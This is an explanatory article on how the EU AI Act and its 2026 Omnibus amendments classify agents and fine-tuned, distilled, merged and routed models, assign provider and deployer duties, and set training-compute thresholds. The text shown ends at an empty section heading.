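# AI systems that fall between legal definitions: agents, fine-tuned, distilled and merged models

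## How AI laws attach duties to categories

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) define categories of things, such as an AI model or an AI system, and of parties, such as a provider or a deployer, and then set out each party's duties for each thing. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was the world's first comprehensive AI law, works this way throughout. An ordinary chatbot fits the Act's definitions easily enough, but AI agents and models made by fine-tuning, distilling or merging other models often match several definitions at once or fit none well.

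Definitions matter so much because anyone applying such a law must decide what a product is and who is responsible for it before working out which duties apply. A mistake at the start therefore affects every later step. A company that wrongly concludes that its product falls outside the high-risk class will never consider the rules on risk management, logging and human oversight, however careful it is otherwise.

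### One product, three parties

Suppose a developer trains a large language model and publishes it under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. A software firm downloads the model, trains it further on job advertisements and CVs, and adds a screen where recruiters can upload applications. The firm sells the result under its own brand as a recruiting assistant that ranks candidates. A supermarket chain buys the assistant and uses it to decide whom to interview.

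Each of the three has a role under the Act's definitions, which the European Commission reproduces online in *Article 3*. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A general-purpose AI model shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. An AI system is a machine-based product that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and in practice it is usually one or more models plus an interface and other software. So the developer is the provider of a model, and the software firm is the provider of a system. The supermarket chain is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes.

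Most of the duties fall on the software firm, in the middle of the supply chain. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI. Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm will need a risk management system, logs, sound data governance and human oversight. It will also have to register the assistant in an EU database and write instructions for the supermarket chain.

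This example can get more complicated. The firm trained the model further, so it may have made a new model and become a model provider too. If the supermarket chain rebuilds the assistant for another use, the chain may change from deployer to provider. If next year's version writes to candidates and books interviews by itself, people will call it an agent, a term the Act does not define.

### The techniques that blur the categories

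A model consists mostly of *weights*, the numbers, often billions, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers step by step to improve the outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or change it.

*Pre-training* is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a very large body of data. *Fine-tuning* then trains the existing weights further on more specific data, as the software firm did with its CVs. The weights may change only slightly, but the model's behaviour can change a good deal.

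In *distillation*, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). The software firm could have used a large model to rank 100,000 CVs, then trained a small model to reproduce the rankings. The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights, even though much of its ability comes from the teacher.

*Merging* combines the weights of two or more trained models into one. The simplest method is to average them, so that a weight of 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4. Merging takes little or no further training, so rules that measure models by the computation spent on training them are hard to apply to merged models.

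An *AI agent* is model-based software that takes in information from its environment and acts on it, for example by searching a database or sending an email. The European Commission's FAQ acknowledges that the term has no legal definition and that people use it for different things, but maintains that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover agents.

The European Commission concedes in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that distillation, merging and quantisation (storing weights at lower precision so that a model runs on cheaper hardware) make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore counts everything a provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as work on the same model, but applies different considerations when somebody else does the work. As a result,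 the developer in the example still has one model after fine-tuning it for recruiting, while the software firm may become the provider of a second model by running the identical fine-tuning on the same weights.

### Two regimes side by side

The Act has separate rules for systems, based on risk, and for general-purpose models, based on capability. This split is partly historical. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, the Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by level of risk, and the Parliament and the Council (the body of national governments) later added a chapter on general-purpose models.

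The Act sorts AI systems into four classes. It prohibits some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU product laws in Annex I, or if its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas including employment. Some other systems, such as chatbots and deepfake generators, carry transparency duties. The rest carry no specific obligations, and the Commission estimated when preparing its proposal that 85% of systems would fall into this class. Classification depends heavily on use, so the same open model could be used in both a high-risk recruiting assistant and a harmless tool for writing birthday cards.

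The rules for models apply regardless of the model's purpose. According to the European Commission, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to the companies that build systems on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes above a certain amount of training compute. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, mitigate risks, report incidents and ensure cybersecurity.

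Open-source release removes some of these duties. If the developer in the example meets the conditions for a free and open-source licence, and its model poses no systemic risk, it need not write documentation for the software firm or the authorities. The legislators reasoned that published weights and information on architecture and usage provide enough transparency. The copyright policy and training summary are still required, because published weights reveal little about the training data.

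A developer that puts its own model into its own product owes both the duties for models and the duties for systems. Classification also determines the regulator. The Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National authorities usually supervise systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, gives the AI Office exclusive competence over a system when the same company or group makes both the system and its model, with some exceptions. The software firm would therefore answer to a national authority for its assistant, while the model's developer would generally answer to the AI Office if it sold the same assistant.

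### The timetable

The Act takes effect in stages, and the Omnibus has moved several of them.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the model duties; transparency duties for systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
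| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products and safety components under Annex I |

The high-risk rules for recruitment were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which moved them to a much later date, entered into force six days before that, on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

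If the software firm puts its assistant on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether an updated product still counts as the same product can therefore determine when duties begin, as well as who bears them.

The Commission can already enforce the duties for models, which had applied for a year before it could investigate or fine anyone (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on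 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

### What Commission guidelines are worth

The Act leaves open some of the most important questions, including when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) states only that people may modify such models into new ones. The Commission set a numerical test in its July 2025 guidelines. Several of the disputed categories rest on such guidance, so its legal status matters.

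The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and that is most of what matters to a company deciding what to do next month. A company on the safe side of a threshold can reasonably expect the Commission to leave it alone, but it cannot be certain, because the Commission reserves the right to assess each case individually. The Court could also later read the Act more strictly or more loosely. The guidelines do not help in a lawsuit over damages, because they interpret only the AI Act.

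The Commission's guidelines are also easier to change than legislation. The Commission changed one of its compute thresholds between the public consultation in spring 2025 and the final text that July, and has promised further updates as the technology develops. The guidance on high-risk systems is even less settled. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the guidelines on high-risk classification, which matter most for a recruiting assistant, as a draft of 19 May 2026.

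### Four ways a definition can fail

The Omnibus is a useful record of definitions that did not work, because legislators had to explain why they were rewriting the law after only two years.

A law's list of prohibited practices can omit a harmful use of AI. The original Act prohibited eight practices, but not "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The European Parliament and Council added a ban after such apps had spread. The Act already covered the apps in part, since its transparency rules require labels on deepfakes, but a label does little to help the person depicted. The new ban covers apps built for this purpose, as well as any other system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards.

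A definition can also cover too much. An AI system that serves as a "safety component" of a regulated product can be high-risk, and the legislators concluded that the term's original wording was unclear enough to include systems that posed no such danger, so they narrowed it. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, which excludes software meant solely for convenience or performance optimisation. However, a component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its maker intended.

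Sometimes two definitions cover the same thing and impose conflicting duties. The closest example in the Omnibus is machinery, where the AI Act and the EU's machinery law applied to the same machines. The legislators moved most of the AI requirements for machinery into the machinery law, to take effect there by 2 August 2028. They described the problem as overlap, which is less serious than conflict. Overlap means duplicate paperwork for a manufacturer, while conflict means that obeying one rule breaks another. Double coverage can also be deliberate, as it is when a company builds a system on its own model.

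The last kind of failure, which is harder to see from the text of a law, occurs when a definition covers a system or model but leaves nobody responsible for it, or nobody who is able to do what the law demands. Under the amended Article 25, a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider must supply documentation and technical access unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. If the software firm had started from a finished chatbot with such a clause in its terms, it would carry every duty of a provider, possibly without any means of learning how the chatbot's maker had trained it or where it tends to fail. A chain of small changes can leave nobody responsible at all. If five firms in turn each fine-tune a model a little, and none does enough to become a provider under the Commission's test, the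 final model may differ considerably from the one that its developer documented, and the rules for models do not require anyone to document the difference.

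## Model or system

In the recruiting example, the developer published a model and a separate software firm built a system on it. The line between model and system is harder to draw when one company sells both as a single product, or when a firm adds a few components to somebody else's model. The AI Act defines an AI system at length but does not define an AI model.

### What makes software an AI system

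The definition in Article 3(1) has seven elements, and the main guide to them is the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The European Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025 and issued the final text on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding either.

Most elements of the definition exclude very little. A system must be machine-based, which covers any computer and even living tissue that computes. It must have some autonomy, but a program that needs a person to type in every input has enough if it works out the output itself. It may keep learning in use after release, but it need not. Its objectives can be explicit, such as a score it was programmed to maximise, or implicit in its training data. Its outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.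 In the Commission's example, a recruitment system that names a candidate to hire makes a recommendation if a person then evaluates it, and a decision if the software applies it automatically. Both are AI systems, and so is an agent that also books the interview.

The most important element of the definition is that a system must infer, from the input it receives, how to generate its outputs. In the Commission's view, this depends largely on how people built the system. A system can qualify if its developers used machine learning, or if they encoded expert knowledge from which the software reasons, as in early programs for medical diagnosis. The definition excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. It also excludes spreadsheets, chess programs that search through moves and score them with a hand-written formula, and forecasts that give last week's average temperature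 as tomorrow's.

Simple statistical models are harder to classify. The Commission also excludes some software that learns from data, including systems that accelerate or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". Logistic regression turns a few weighted factors into a probability, and lenders have long used it to score loan applicants. Suppose the software firm replaced its language model with a logistic regression on exam grades and years of experience. The Commission treats long-established use as a sign of "basic data processing", which would favour exclusion. But its examples here are faster weather simulations and satellite bandwidth, not software that judges people, so the firm would be unwise to rely on the exclusion.

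A product built on a large language model easily meets all seven elements of the EU definition of an AI system. Those elements help distinguish AI from other software, but not a system from the model inside it. The European Commission expressly leaves the difference between AI systems and general-purpose models outside its guidelines on the definition.

### The undefined half

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as "an AI model" that meets further conditions, without explaining what an AI model is. This gap is common. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model.

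Much of the confusion has been traced to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition of an AI system the EU largely adopted. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the world outside the system, like the floor plan a robot vacuum cleaner uses. In 2022 it revised its diagram to label the part that turns inputs into outputs the "AI model". By 2024 it was using the word in at least five senses in one document, including a core component of a system and any function from inputs to outputs. Under that last sense, it is hard to name anything a system does that its model does not. The OECD could accept this ambiguity because it deliberately left questions of liability to others, but the EU then assigned separate duties to models and systems.

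The Act's best guidance is in recital 97, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces. Under the recital, models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own. They need further components, "such as for example a user interface", to become systems. The interface is only an example, and the recital does not explain how much of an interface is enough.

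Sun and colleagues propose a sharper distinction for neural networks. The model is the trained parameters (the weights) and the architecture, and the system is the model plus other components, including an interface for processing inputs and outputs. This is easy to check, because a part belongs to the model only if training produced it or it is part of the network's layout. But weights cannot run without code that feeds text in and reads text out, and if that code counts as an interface, every usable model is already a system.

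Article 3(66) adds another category, the general-purpose AI system, which is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. A general chatbot qualifies, but the recruiting assistant probably does not because it does only one job, even though its underlying model could do many.

### Four products

| Product | The model | The system | Who has which duties |
|---|---|---|---|
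| Bare API | The weights and architecture on the developer's servers | Whatever a customer builds | Developer: model duties. Customer: duties for its own system |
| Chatbot on the company's own model | The language model | The model with its chat page, filters and stored conversations | The company: model duties and transparency duties |
| Another developer's model with a fixed system prompt and a search tool | The unchanged weights and architecture | The model, prompt, search tool and interface together | Developer: model duties. The firm that added the rest: system duties, depending on the use |
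| Product that routes each request to one of several models | Each separately pre-trained model | The whole product, including the router | Each model's provider: model duties. The product's provider: one set of system duties |

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's program send text to the developer's servers and receive the reply. Recital 97 lists APIs among the ways of placing a *model* on the market, so an API cannot by itself make a model a system, even though it is called an interface. The classification is less clear when the developer adds things behind the API, such as a filter that blocks certain requests, a web search or a memory of earlier conversations. Under the definition by Sun and colleagues, the result looks like a system. The developer might then have to mark the generated text as artificial, instead of leaving that to its customers. The Commission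 has not set the point at which such additions turn an API into a system.

The chatbot case is simpler because the chatbot's maker owes both sets of duties. On the system side, the maker must tell users they are dealing with a machine and mark the output as artificial. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council gave providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to start marking. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says on its page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the extra time does not apply to the other transparency duties.

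A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every user's message. It can greatly change a product's behaviour without changing the model's weights. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault, rather than the underlying model's developer, because components they had added at the system level had led the model to produce the obscene replies.

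The better reading is that a firm that adds a prompt and a search tool changes only the system and does not become the provider of a new model. The European Commission's general standard for becoming one is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Web search may well add capabilities, but the Commission's numerical test counts only training compute, and writing a prompt uses none. Tools still have some bearing on how the Commission classifies the model. When a developer argues that its model is not among the most advanced, the Commission advises it to describe the "expected tool use" as part of the evidence.

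Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A company could pre-train three models separately, using 6 × 10^24, 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and sell them behind one router. Their combined training compute would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold, but the presumption applies to each model separately and none of the three exceeds the threshold alone.

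Suppose the company instead makes two versions from a single pre-training run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and gives each a further 3 × 10^24 of training. Under the Commission's rule on a provider's later work, both versions count as the same model. Each version took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to make, which is under the threshold, but together they took 1.2 × 10^25, which is over it. The guidelines do not specify which figure counts. The lower one seems more natural, because the Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and each version's extra training contributed nothing to the other's capabilities.

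### When a model counts as released

The Act applies to a system when its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. For general-purpose models, the rules cover only placing on the market, according to the text of Article 1 in *Chapter I*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anybody pays.

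The European Commission gives nine examples. Six are ways of providing the model or access to it: a software library, an API, a public repository, a physical copy, a cloud service, and a copy on a customer's own machines. Two others, a chatbot on a website and a mobile app in an app store, are products that contain the model. A company therefore cannot avoid the model duties by selling only finished products.

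In the ninth example, a model counts as released if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A developer would meet this condition by screening its own job applicants in Dublin with an unreleased model, but not by using the model to tidy up meeting notes. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to anything the company provides and do not affect anyone's rights.

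Safety researchers worry about a developer using its newest model to build the next one. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such internal use, and notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. California's law on frontier models, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

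A decent argument that the Act does apply relies on its rules for systems. Suppose a developer gives staff in its Paris office a coding assistant built on an unreleased model. The assistant is an AI system, since nothing in Article 3(1) requires outside users. "Putting into service" expressly includes a provider's own use in the EU, so the developer has put the system into service. Under recital 97, a company's own model counts as placed on the market once the company puts into service a system that contains it, so the duties for models apply.

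This argument seems to leave the exemption for purely internal processes, in the same recital, with no effect. The exemption may still prevail for ordinary models. But the recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so developers of the most advanced models can rely on the exemption much less.

Pistillo also makes a more direct argument, which is less convincing. An EU law on deforestation defines "in the course of a commercial activity" to include use in a trader's own business. If the phrase means the same in the AI Act, almost any internal business use of a model would count as a release. But the Commission would then have had no reason to limit its example to essential processes and those that affect people's rights.

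Even if internal use is covered in principle, Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A model built specially to run experiments might qualify. A general model that the developer also plans to sell, or that its lawyers also use, probably would not, because research would not be its sole purpose. It is also unclear whether a developer whose staff use the model only in San Francisco has put anything into service in the EU.

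**Models first supplied abroad.** Suppose a Canadian developer licenses a model to an American firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Germany. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market when the app is, and the Canadian developer to be its provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding use in the EU, including use inside other companies' systems. If the American firm sells the app in Germany anyway, it becomes the model's provider and has to document the model, even though it did not train it.

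**Testing before release.** Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release. Both exclusions end at release, so neither settles whether a test is itself a release. The Commission's list of examples does not cover the three most common kinds of test, and their status is uncertain.

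In an A/B test, a company gives some users of an existing product a new version and compares the results. If the new version comes from the same pre-training run as the old one, the Commission regards it as the same model, which is already on the market. If it comes from a new run, the company is offering the public a new model through a chatbot on a website, which almost exactly matches one of the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market. This should hold even if only 1% of users see the new version.

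A private preview gives a few chosen customers early access. The Commission considers a model placed on the market when its developer first makes it available to "a downstream actor" in the EU, and one customer is enough. A preview in which a European company starts building a product therefore probably places the model on the market. The case that a preview falls outside this definition is stronger if the developer has hired outside experts only to look for faults.

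Public test arenas are the hardest of the three. Visitors to these websites compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and developers sometimes enter models they have not yet announced. Europeans can use the model, the lack of a fee is irrelevant, and the developer has commercial reasons for taking part. However, access is temporary and the purpose is to measure the model. A cautious developer would have its documentation ready before entering a model.

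The Act sets out a procedure for testing high-risk systems on the public before release, but has no equivalent for models. Under Article 60, providers can test these systems in real-world conditions according to a plan and with safeguards. The European Parliament and Council extended this in the Omnibus from the uses in Annex III to many of the products in Annex I.

Some duties apply before a model is released. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, even if training has not begun.

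### Who supervises

When a company builds products on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office is usually the only regulator for the model and for the systems built on it. The Omnibus extended this rule to cases where one company in a group develops the model and another develops the system. Without that change, a company could have switched regulators by keeping the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another. The rule covers any system "based on" the model, whether the system has one purpose or many.

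The European Parliament and Council made four exceptions, mostly where a specialised authority already exists:

- systems related to products under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide, insofar as Article 74(6) covers them
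- systems for the administration of justice

National authorities supervise these. One developer could therefore answer to the AI Office for a recruiting assistant and to national authorities for a tool that helps judges research the law, even if both use the same model.

The AI Office also has sole authority over systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. This applies regardless of who made the model. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for systems that EU institutions use.

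This competence covers providers, and deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider. If the model's developer sold the recruiting assistant to the supermarket chain, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise the chain for the same software. A national authority that suspects the developer of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to look into it. The Office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it will not.

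Routing also causes a problem, because the amended Article 75 refers to "the model" in the singular. If a company's product sends easy requests to its own model and difficult ones to a competitor's, the company developed the system but only one of the two models. The article has no rule for deciding whether the AI Office or a national authority is in charge in that case.

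## When a model counts as general-purpose

The AI Office's powers over models and the model duties cover only general-purpose models. Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose if it displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of a variety of downstream systems or applications, regardless of how the provider releases it. The definition expressly includes models that learn from large amounts of data by *self-supervision* (predicting parts of the data, such as the next word, without labels from people), but models that learn in other ways can also qualify.

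The definition gives no way to measure any of these terms. A language model that translates, summarises and writes code performs three tasks, one (producing text) or several hundred, depending on how finely one divides them. There is also no minimum standard for performing them "competently". Two recitals help a little. Under recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (individual weights) and was trained on "a large amount of data" using self-supervision at scale. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example. Neither clearly covers a model of 600 million parameters that writes decent essays, and "a large amount of data" is about as vague as "significant generality".

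The European Commission concluded that it could not list the abilities a general-purpose model must have, because such models vary too much. It also wanted a test that a small firm could apply with little effort, so it chose to measure the computation used in training.

### The 10^23 criterion

Under the July 2025 guidelines, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including code and speech) or generate images or video from text.

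Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so a single threshold can account for both. According to the European Commission, training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP, which ties the criterion to recital 98. The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission considers them flexible enough to include.

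The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". A model that meets it is still not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it lacks generality, and a model that fails it is general-purpose if it has enough. These are the main examples in the guidelines:

| Model | Training compute | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad web text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Likely |
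| Speech transcription | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, it generates text | No, if it does only this |
| Music from prompts that include lyrics | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, singing counts as speech | No, if it does only this |
| Sound effects, with some incoherent speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if it does only this |
| Chess or video games | 10^24 FLOP | No, wrong kind of output | No |
| Weather | 10^24 FLOP | No, wrong kind of output | No |
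| Language model with a narrow range of tasks | 10^22 FLOP | No, too little compute | No |

The chess and weather models are easy to classify, since the criterion and common sense agree. Transcription and music are the exceptions, and both depend on the model doing nothing else. A speech model that also translates and answers spoken questions would have a much weaker case for an exception. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* points out that the user supplies the words in the music example. A model that wrote its own lyrics on any subject would use language more broadly, and the example does not settle how to classify it.

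Every exception in the guidelines' examples is a model that meets the criterion but is not general-purpose. The Commission gives no example of a model that fails the criterion but is still general-purpose. A model that controls many kinds of robot, for instance, might cook, clean and stack shelves but output only movements. It would fail the condition on outputs however much compute its developer had used, and the developer would have to decide whether it was general-purpose from the wording of Article 3(63) alone.

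The Commission also applies its own criterion loosely. It treats a model that sharpens low-resolution images as meeting the criterion because the model generates images, even though the criterion covers only images generated from text. The model is too narrow to count as general-purpose either way, but the example suggests that providers should not rely on a very literal reading of the criterion.

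### Why 10^22 became 10^23

The Commission's spring 2025 consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP and, according to Bird & Bird, had no condition on outputs. The Commission explains the tenfold increase to 10^23 FLOP in a footnote. Its original reference list of models with about a billion parameters included several trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. Academic groups and non-profits had trained these purely for research, so the Commission decided they did not represent the models the Act should cover.

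That reason concerns who trains small models and has little to do with what the models can do. A language model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP met the draft criterion but does not meet the final one, although its abilities are the same. Companies can also train models of that size.

Two of the eight unnamed models in the final reference list show that the criterion can conflict with recital 98. One has 3.8 billion parameters, which suggests that it is general-purpose under the recital, but it took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, too little to meet the criterion. The other took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to suggest that it is general-purpose under the criterion, although its 600 million parameters are well below the recital's one billion. The guidelines are not binding, so the provider of the larger model would take a risk by relying on the compute figure alone.

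### The second tier

The threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP, is a hundred times higher and has a firmer legal basis, because Article 51(2) of the Act sets it. A model above it is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.

The European Commission interprets this as a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that is among the most advanced one year may be ordinary two years later. The 10^25 FLOP threshold, however, stays fixed until the Commission changes it through a delegated act (secondary legislation that the Commission adopts). As developers train larger models, more models will exceed the threshold while falling well short of the most advanced.

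The Act deals with this partly by letting providers rebut the presumption when they notify the Commission of a model. The provider bears the burden of proof and must supply substantiated arguments, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission then assesses whether these arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model is at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than one whose model is at 5 × 10^25.

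Safeguards do not strengthen this argument. If a model could assist with a cyberattack but has a filter that blocks such requests, the Commission regards the risk as still present and the filter as one way of managing it. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. After that, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

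Rebuttal is harder before training starts, when the provider has no model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that providers could compare the planned model with existing ones. That is reasonable for a slightly larger version of a familiar design, but much less so for a model trained with a new method.

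The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if the model has capabilities *or an impact* equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* includes the number of parameters and the size of the dataset among the criteria, and the European Commission also lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools. A fairly modest model with very many users could therefore qualify.

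The duties of a designated model's provider start when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons, and it can ask again six months after a refusal. Under the guidelines, a provider whose model was presumed to be advanced has no such periodic review, even if newer models have overtaken it. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model, the duties instead apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may be fined.

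### How to estimate compute

The Commission accepts two main ways of estimating compute. The first uses the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of *tokens* (words or parts of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, and working backwards through the model to determine how each parameter should change takes about four more.

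For the model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the calculation is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The formula is for *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models have a *mixture-of-experts* design and use only some of their parameters for each token. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active ones. The formula also ignores some operations that grow with the length of the text, but the effect is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

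The second method uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieved. One image generator in the annex to the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours, so N × L is 200,000 × 3,600, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. The European Commission assumes a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%. The result is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10^23.

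This model is almost exactly at the first threshold, and the 50% figure is an assumption. At 40%, the estimate would fall to 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and the model would no longer meet the criterion.

Providers can use any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report and they document their assumptions. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore allowing for a true figure between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25, and the upper part of that range is over the systemic-risk threshold.

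The choice of method can matter even more than the margin. When Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. For example, the formula based on design might give 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose hardware records give 1.12 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both estimates and taking their geometric mean, which here is about 9.5 × 10^24. The Commission instead lets the provider choose the method, although a provider whose hardware records gave the higher figure would struggle to argue that the lower one was its best judgement.

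### Two thresholds, two counts

The two thresholds count different operations. The guidelines use "training compute" for both counts, which makes the difference easy to miss.

| | General-purpose | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus a condition on outputs | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Source | Commission guidelines | Article 51(2) |
| What to count | *Training compute*: operations that directly contribute to updating the weights | *Cumulative training compute*: in general, everything that contributed to the model's capabilities |
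| Effect | An indication, which the model's actual generality can override | A presumption, which the provider must rebut |

The European Commission's cumulative count includes, for example, compute used to generate synthetic training data that the provider does not publish. The Commission has special rules for combined weights and teacher models. It excludes compute used for model evaluations, safety testing, and experiments whose only benefit was what people learned from them.

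Suppose a provider uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP to update a model's weights and 4 × 10^22 to generate private training data. The total is 1.2 × 10^23, but only the first figure counts towards the general-purpose threshold, so the model is below it. Both figures count towards the systemic-risk threshold. If the provider used a hundred times as much compute for each step (8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP), the model would exceed that threshold with a total of 1.2 × 10^25.

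The narrower count is harder to apply to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training then reinforces what worked. The attempts do not change any weights, but the model would have nothing to learn from without them. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Treating the attempts as contributing "directly" to the updates could thus raise the count by a factor of more than 500.

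The study would include them because the games were useful mainly to the version of the program that had played them. This seems right, and the cumulative count almost certainly includes them. But the Commission does not mention the issue in its definition of the narrower count, and language models are now also trained with reinforcement learning.

### What compute leaves out

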